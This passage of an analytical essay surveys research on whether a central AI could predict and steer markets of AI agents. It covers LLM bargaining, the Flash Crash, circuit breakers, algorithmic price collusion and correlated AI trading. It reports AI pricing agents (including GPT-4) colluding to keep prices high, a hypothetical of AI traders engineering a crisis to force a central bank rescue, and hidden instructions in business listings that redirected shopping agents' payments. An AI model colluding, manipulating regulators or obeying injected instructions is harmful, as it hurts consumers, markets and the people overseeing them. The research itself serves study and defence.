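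A very intelligent forecaster that assumed perfectly rational bargaining would have been less accurate about these results than one that knew these models tend to split the gains more evenly than equilibrium theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the gains, but buyers playing against their own model got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, the theory predicted 91% and the buyer got 71%.

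Even an accurate picture of the other side may not help an agent bargain. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials, they told one side which terms mattered most to the other. The informed agent used this correctly in its private reasoning, yet informed sellers did worse than uninformed ones, and their buyers did better. The sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. Requiring agents to state what they would demand in exchange for each concession did not make the final deals more efficient.

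The models in that study were much weaker than today's best, so a more capable central AI might not have this problem. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about predicting a society, because they measure what one model gains from another in small markets or two-sided deals.

These studies give only a partial idea of how large a lead a central AI might have. In Liang and Xu's study, the strongest group of models achieved 98.9% of the possible gains, and the weakest group 91.0%. The weakest group also accepted contracts that would lose money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did when paired with copies of themselves. But these models were publicly available, so someone with a weak agent could have switched to a strong one. A central AI's lead would last longer if nobody else could get an equally good model, and none of the studies measured that kind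 of lead.

### When the agents understand the steerer better

A controller can also be weaker than the agents it is trying to steer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) considers a central bank in this position.

Brunnermeier worries that AI traders could learn how the people at a central bank think and react, while those people couldn't follow how the traders decide. He calls this "asymmetric understanding". It differs from the asymmetric information economists usually study, in which one side knows facts the other doesn't but both think about the world in the same terms. The traders might use this advantage to engineer a crisis that forces the bank to rescue them, without anyone at the bank recognising the plan in time.

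In his slides, Brunnermeier describes a market that can work out its best response to any policy, while the bank can't predict that response. He recommends that the bank play "max-min", choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. Suppose the bank's losses are as follows.

| | Market behaves as expected | Market exploits the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Finely tuned rule** | 1 | 20 |
| **Blunt rule** | 4 | 6 |

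A bank that can't predict the market should use the blunt rule, because it will then never lose more than 6. If it could predict the market, it would use the finely tuned rule whenever it expected normal behaviour.

Real randomness can also protect the weaker side, as it did for Holmes. If a regulator can inspect only one of two banks each quarter and tosses a coin to choose, neither bank can tell whether it is safe to hide its risks. Central banks sometimes rely on vagueness instead, keeping their intentions unclear so that traders won't count on a rescue. Brunnermeier thinks this would stop working, presumably because AI traders could infer the rule behind the vagueness, which they couldn't do with a coin toss because it follows no rule.

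Brunnermeier also suggests that central banks should rely less on markets to carry out their policies and should try to influence how AI models are trained. Saphir, reporting on the meeting for Reuters, writes that Brunnermeier sees a case for central banks to be more opaque, because predictability helps their opponents. He describes his paper as speculative and concentrates on extreme scenarios, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of what will.

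In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, given at the same meeting, the economist Raghuram Rajan asks whether the contest will be between humans and AI, or between humans with AI on both sides. A central bank with its own AI might close much of the gap. He also argues that differences in how companies design and train their models make AI traders less predictable and less able to coordinate. As an illustration, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three different poems. This one example is weak evidence, but a central AI facing many kinds of model would have to study each kind separately.

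If the central AI is the stronger side, the ordinary agents are in the central bank's position and can use the same defences. Suppose a shopping agent refuses to pay more than $30 for any book. The central AI can't sell it a book for $31, even if it predicts the agent perfectly. The agent will also turn down a $35 book that is worth $50 to its user, but the rule limits how much the central AI can gain from understanding the agent. Liang and Xu recommend a similar safeguard for weaker models, an automatic check that rejects any contract that would lose money.

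Blunt rules make agents easier to predict but harder to exploit. Randomness makes their individual choices harder to predict. Neither protects agents from a central AI that also controls something they need, such as electricity.

### When everyone has an agent

Large companies already have a lead in capability over their customers. In notes published in *The economics of agents* (Cowen 2026), Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, calls companies "in some sense the original superintelligence". A travel website can spend years learning when tired customers will accept overpriced insurance at the end of a booking, while each customer spends a few seconds on the decision.

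Collison expects personal AI agents to reduce this advantage. Coupons let companies charge careful shoppers less than careless ones, but they stop working if every shopper's agent finds every coupon. Companies also earn money from people who forget to cancel subscriptions, and an agent wouldn't forget. He thinks companies would gain more from improving their products if people always spent at least ten hours researching a purchase.

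In these cases, the company had power because customers weren't paying attention, so its power depended on the gap between it and its customers rather than on its own capability. A central AI that steered people by exploiting their predictable mistakes would likewise lose influence as those people's agents improved. Its forecasts might get better or worse. Collison doesn't know whether agents will all settle on the same few products, which would make total sales easier to predict, or choose different products to suit each person's tastes.

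His argument assumes that the agents will act in the consumer's interest. An agent from a company that also sells the products, or takes payments from those that do, could widen the gap instead, and the results of Project Deal suggest that its user might not notice. Cowen adds that suppliers may try to collude through their agents, or the agents may collude without the suppliers intending it, causing some prices to climb for a while and then fall suddenly when the collusion breaks down.

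## What markets run by algorithms show

Algorithms have traded shares and set prices for years, so there is some evidence about whether large numbers of them settle into patterns that an overseer can foresee and correct. The overseers so far have been exchanges and human regulators, with mixed results. They failed to foresee a crash that took minutes, but a five-second pause in trading stopped the worst of it. They have had more trouble with pricing programs that raise prices slowly and fairly predictably.

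### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4% when they suddenly fell another 5–6%, then rebounded. These figures come from TraderPlanet's excerpt of a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American shares and futures. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* puts the loss at over a trillion dollars within 30 minutes.

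Regulators traced the flash crash of May 6, 2010 to a single order. A fund company was selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) recalls in the statement *Crash Cart* that bad economic news from Europe had already left the market short of buyers. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company's program sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

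Trading volume was a poor guide to how many buyers there were. Suppose traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders buy those contracts and trade them back and forth among themselves, volume may rise to 200,000. The program then sells 18,000, although no new buyer has appeared. The regulators found that in one 14-second period, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second) exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

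*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compares records of every trade on the day of the crash with those from the three days before. It finds that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell, so a forecaster who had studied these traders could have predicted how they would behave during the crash. To predict the crash itself, the forecaster would also have needed to know about the large automated sell order placed that day and work out how the selling program and the high-frequency traders' programs would affect each other.

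Nobody in charge did so, and the regulators took almost five months to explain the crash, publishing their findings on 30 September. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to market manipulation.

Stopping the fall in futures was much easier. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds because the next orders would have moved the price too far. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund company's program kept selling for several more minutes. The safeguard needed no model of the trading programs, which supports the view that steering needs little prediction. But it covered only futures, and in the share market over 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% away from those moments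 earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

### The record of circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. The United States had one for the whole share market in 2010, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell slightly less than that in the Flash Crash. Regulators soon added pauses for individual shares, which they later replaced with limits on how far a price could move in a few minutes. They also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

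The new rules have had mixed results. The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but on three of those days the market closed below its level at the halt. These further falls don't necessarily mean the breaker failed, because a pause can bring back buyers who have withdrawn but can't remove a good reason to sell.

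On 24 August 2015, the rules for individual securities triggered nearly 1,300 trading halts. Many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, sold for far less than the shares they held were worth, partly because traders couldn't price a fund while some of those shares were halted.

China's attempt at trading halts went worst. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the market paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than half an hour in total. The regulator then suspended the rule. Reflexivity is the likely explanation, since anyone who wanted to sell after a 5% fall had to hurry before the market closed at 7%. The second American threshold is 13%, which leaves much more room after the first halt. Most traders in China were individuals, so this is only indirect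 evidence about algorithms, but programs could rush to sell much faster.

### How sellers learn to keep prices high

Pricing programs produce a more regular pattern. In the pricing game described at the start, a seller that cuts its price earns 14 for that round instead of 10, but its rival can punish it in later rounds. Suppose the rival charges the low price for the next round or two, and the first seller keeps its price low too. Each earns 6 per round until both return to the high price.

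| Round | Never cuts | Cuts once, one round of punishment | Cuts once, two rounds of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| **2** | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **3** | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| **4** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | 40 | 40 | 36 |

One round of punishment cancels the gain from cutting the price, and a second leaves the seller 4 worse off. A seller that cut its price every time prices recovered would average 8.67 a round, less than the 10 it would earn by never cutting.

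A program can discover this through Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an entry for each price it could charge in each situation. Each entry estimates the profit from charging that price now plus the profit from later rounds, which counts slightly less. After each round, the program adjusts the entry it just used. It starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to whichever price has the highest entry. If price cuts keep leading to rounds with low profits, the entry for cutting falls below the entry for keeping the price high.

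In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of these programs compete in a simulated market. Each program could charge 15 different prices and remembered only the last round's prices, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The programs couldn't communicate and knew nothing about the market at the start. They still reached profits 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on how they learned.

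Nearly every pair of programs settled down, although no theorem guaranteed this and learning agents in other games can behave chaotically. At the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, 64% of pairs ended with constant prices and 24% in a two-round cycle. The average profit gain was 85%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. An overseer that had run the experiment once could therefore predict the average result of another thousand runs very well. It would predict a particular pair's prices less well, since even identical programs ended up charging the same constant price in only about a quarter of runs.

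Calvano and colleagues concluded that punishment kept prices high. When they forced one seller to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both then gradually returned to the old price. Sellers also colluded less when they gave future profits less weight. When a profit in the next round counted only 35% as much as one now, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%.

### Whether the punishment is real

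*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained 1,024 new pairs and again found high prices, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A one-round price cut imposed by the researchers lost money in 92% of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts. But rivals also lowered their prices when the researchers forced a seller to raise its price, which a cartel would have little reason to punish.

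The researchers then stopped the programs from learning and calculated the best possible plan against each one, which raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. So the high prices lasted largely because neither program tried the strategy that would have beaten the other. Calvano and colleagues had found that sellers typically lost only about 0.2% by not playing a best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test considered only one price change at a time, while their own plan could keep deviating. They also trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and found an average gain of 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that longer training reduces the possible gain without eliminating it.

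These calculations show how much a predictor gains from having copies. With both tables, the researchers could trace what would follow from each of the 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every starting point led to the same price or cycle of prices. A central AI with the tables could predict every later price exactly and take the extra 17.5% for itself.

Breaking up the pairs, so that each program faced one trained in a different run, cut prices from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. An overseer could do this without predicting any prices, but it would have to keep doing it. When Calvano and colleagues swapped partners but let the programs keep learning, the programs partly rebuilt their high prices over tens of thousands of further rounds.

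Giving sellers more prices to choose from also kept prices lower. With 200 possible prices and the same amount of training, prices rose only 23% of the way to the monopoly level. The pairs also ended up almost exactly alike, so the extra choices made these sellers easier to predict.

### From simulated sellers to real ones

Q-learning is probably too slow to cause much collusion in live markets. At one typical setting, the programs in the 2020 study needed 850,000 rounds to settle, or about 19 months at one round a minute. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls learning in real time impractical for this reason. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the results from swapping partners suggest that most of the coordination would disappear once the program competed against real rivals.

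*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced kind of algorithm learned to collude much sooner in some runs, with each seller playing a best reply to the other. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested language models. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, reading the recent market history and their own notes before each one. Nobody told them to collude, yet they charged well above the competitive price, and they often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. Small changes in the wording of their instructions also changed how high they set prices. An overseer could have predicted that prices would be too high, but it would have needed to see each firm's private instructions to predict by how much.

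According to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), many pricing algorithms that guarantee no swap regret don't collude, under a reasonable definition of collusion. No swap regret means that a seller would have gained almost nothing by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. A regulator could in principle require firms to use these non-colluding algorithms, which would prevent collusion without anyone having to detect it.

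The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as more frequent changes or faster reactions to rivals. About a fifth of stations made at least two such changes within four weeks, mostly in the summer of 2017.

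Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, summarise the results in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by about 15% on average. In areas with only two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher if all of them adopted than if none did. Assad and colleagues found no increase in those areas when only some stations adopted, and none at stations without local competitors. If the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation.

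Germany requires fuel stations to report their prices to a public database so that drivers can compare them, but the database also lets pricing software detect a rival's price cut at once. In areas where every station adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A seller gains little from a cut that its rivals match within minutes, so the policy may have weakened the incentive to lower prices.

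Regulators have found it hard to respond because competition law in most countries targets agreements between firms, and these programs don't need to communicate. Clark and Ershov suggest testing pricing software in simulated markets and flagging any that punishes price cuts. This test could mislead, since the programs Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied would look like cartel members even though a better strategy could have beaten them. Measuring the resulting prices might be more useful.

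### Patterns that fade once traders know them

Patterns in share returns are less durable. In 2016 the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested 97 signals that researchers had found to predict which shares would do well. Compared with the original data, returns from trading on a signal were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treated the first drop as an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck. They attributed the further drop to investors who had read the research and traded on it.

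Later tests only partly confirm this. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller examined 241 signals in 39 countries and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States, possibly because trading on them is cheaper there. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that language models could predict share returns from news headlines, but the profits shrank as more investors began using such models.

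A pattern is likely to fade if agents that notice it can profit by acting on it. High petrol prices can last because a station gains little from cutting its price when its rivals will match the cut. To make forecasts that last, a central AI should therefore look for patterns that nobody can profit from breaking. It can also predict roughly how fast the other patterns will fade, since a published American trading signal loses a little over half its value on average.

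### Shopping agents that take the first offer

Language-model agents have predictable habits of their own. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which assistants shopped for customers and other agents represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as a particular dish and live music, and an order was worth nothing if any of them was missing. The assistants had to find suitable businesses, ask about prices and amenities, and pay.

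When each assistant received the three best matches, some models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. When the market returned 100 results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Assistants accepted it 60–100% of the time, while third offers usually had almost no chance. An overseer could predict most sales by checking which business replied first. But any business could win customers by replying faster, without improving its food or lowering its prices. The market's operator could try to prevent this by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

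Some businesses in the experiment wrote descriptions containing hidden instructions to the AI assistants. These instructions redirected most or all of the payments made by several weaker models, including GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted them almost completely. Today's models are far more capable and may have overcome both this weakness and the habit of accepting the first offer, though even the strongest models tested had that habit.

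### When agents think alike

Agents that share a habit are easier to predict, but one mistake can affect all of them. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 situations. They split each trade into a part that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value and a part that didn't. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of the variance in the second part. If that part were independent across models, averaging over enough of them would cancel it out.

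More capable models were also more alike, but whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. This weakens Rajan's argument that differences between companies' models will keep AI traders from moving together, though the sample was only seven models.

Ross and colleagues then let the models trade in a simulated market for one share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times what it had been with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

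Uniformity therefore makes a society easier to predict and to destabilise. A central AI that had the shared model and knew what the agents were reading could forecast their trades. If it also controlled what they read, it could steer those trades, as could anyone else who planted a false story.

### When agents sell together

Agents can also move together because they follow similar rules, whatever model they run on. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage many people's savings. The agents follow fixed rules, but Kohli used measurements of real language models to set how closely their opinions agree. If the average correlation between agents' opinions is *r*, *N* agents are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. When one company supplies about 80% of the agents, as in current chatbot use, *r* is about 0.49, and a million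 agents are equivalent to roughly two independent investors. Even if countless companies had equal shares, that number would rise only to 3.5.

Market-wide selling in the simulation came mainly from automatic limits on risk, not from this agreement. The agents' opinions were mostly about which shares to prefer, so an agent that sold one share usually bought another. A risk limit might require an agent to keep the yearly volatility of a client's portfolio, a measure of how much its value swings, at or below 12%. If volatility doubles to 24%, the agent sells half the client's shares. When many agents see the same rise in volatility and follow similar rules, they all sell at once, which pushes prices down and volatility up.

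Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents caused a fall of at least 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market and at least 2.2% when they managed 15%. The table shows how different interventions changed the 1.4% figure.

| Intervention | Change in the fall caused by agents |
|---|---|
| **Ten equally popular AI companies** | No measurable change |
| **Spreading each trade over five days** | −24% |
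| **Limiting agents' share of trading when it surges** | −35% |
| **Giving agents different risk limits** | −52% |
| **The last three together** | −63% |

The interventions that worked didn't require anyone to predict when a crash would start. The number of AI companies still mattered when one company's model misread the news. The error caused a fall of about 1% if that company was dominant, compared with 0.2% if it was one of ten equal companies.

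An overseer could also see the danger in advance by using an index that Kohli built from the agents' total trading, the market's volatility and how far trades move prices. In simulated economies not used to fit the forecast, the index explained 56% of the variation in later selling risk, while the market share of the AI companies explained none. Ordinary volatility was also a poor warning sign, since it rose only from 19.5% to 19.7% when agents managed 15% of the market.

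Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, or 2.5 with the three interventions. They didn't deepen the slower decline of 2008, because they sold early and bought again before the bottom. These numbers depend on a model with only 20 large American companies and no traders who try to profit from the agents' selling. Such traders might steady the market by buying when the agents sell, or make the fall worse by selling first.

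### What no market has tested

All these markets are much simpler than a society of AIs. The simulated sellers could only choose a price, and the petrol stations sold a standard product. None of the agents could invent a product, form a company or persuade others to leave the market. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the discoveries that Hayek considered the main reason for competition.

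The agents also had to accept rules that the exchanges enforced. After the Flash Crash, exchanges could cancel thousands of trades because every trader had already agreed to rules that allowed this. A central AI might face agents that dispute its authority or move their business elsewhere.

No market has included a highly capable central AI, so this evidence could lead us to overestimate or underestimate what one could do. Such an AI might have noticed within seconds that the fund company's program was counting resold contracts as new demand, which regulators took months to establish. But it might face agents that study it in return, like the AI traders in Brunnermeier's scenario that engineer a crisis to force a rescue. The five-second pause worked on programs that weren't trying to cause a crash, but traders who were could have started selling again as soon as it ended.
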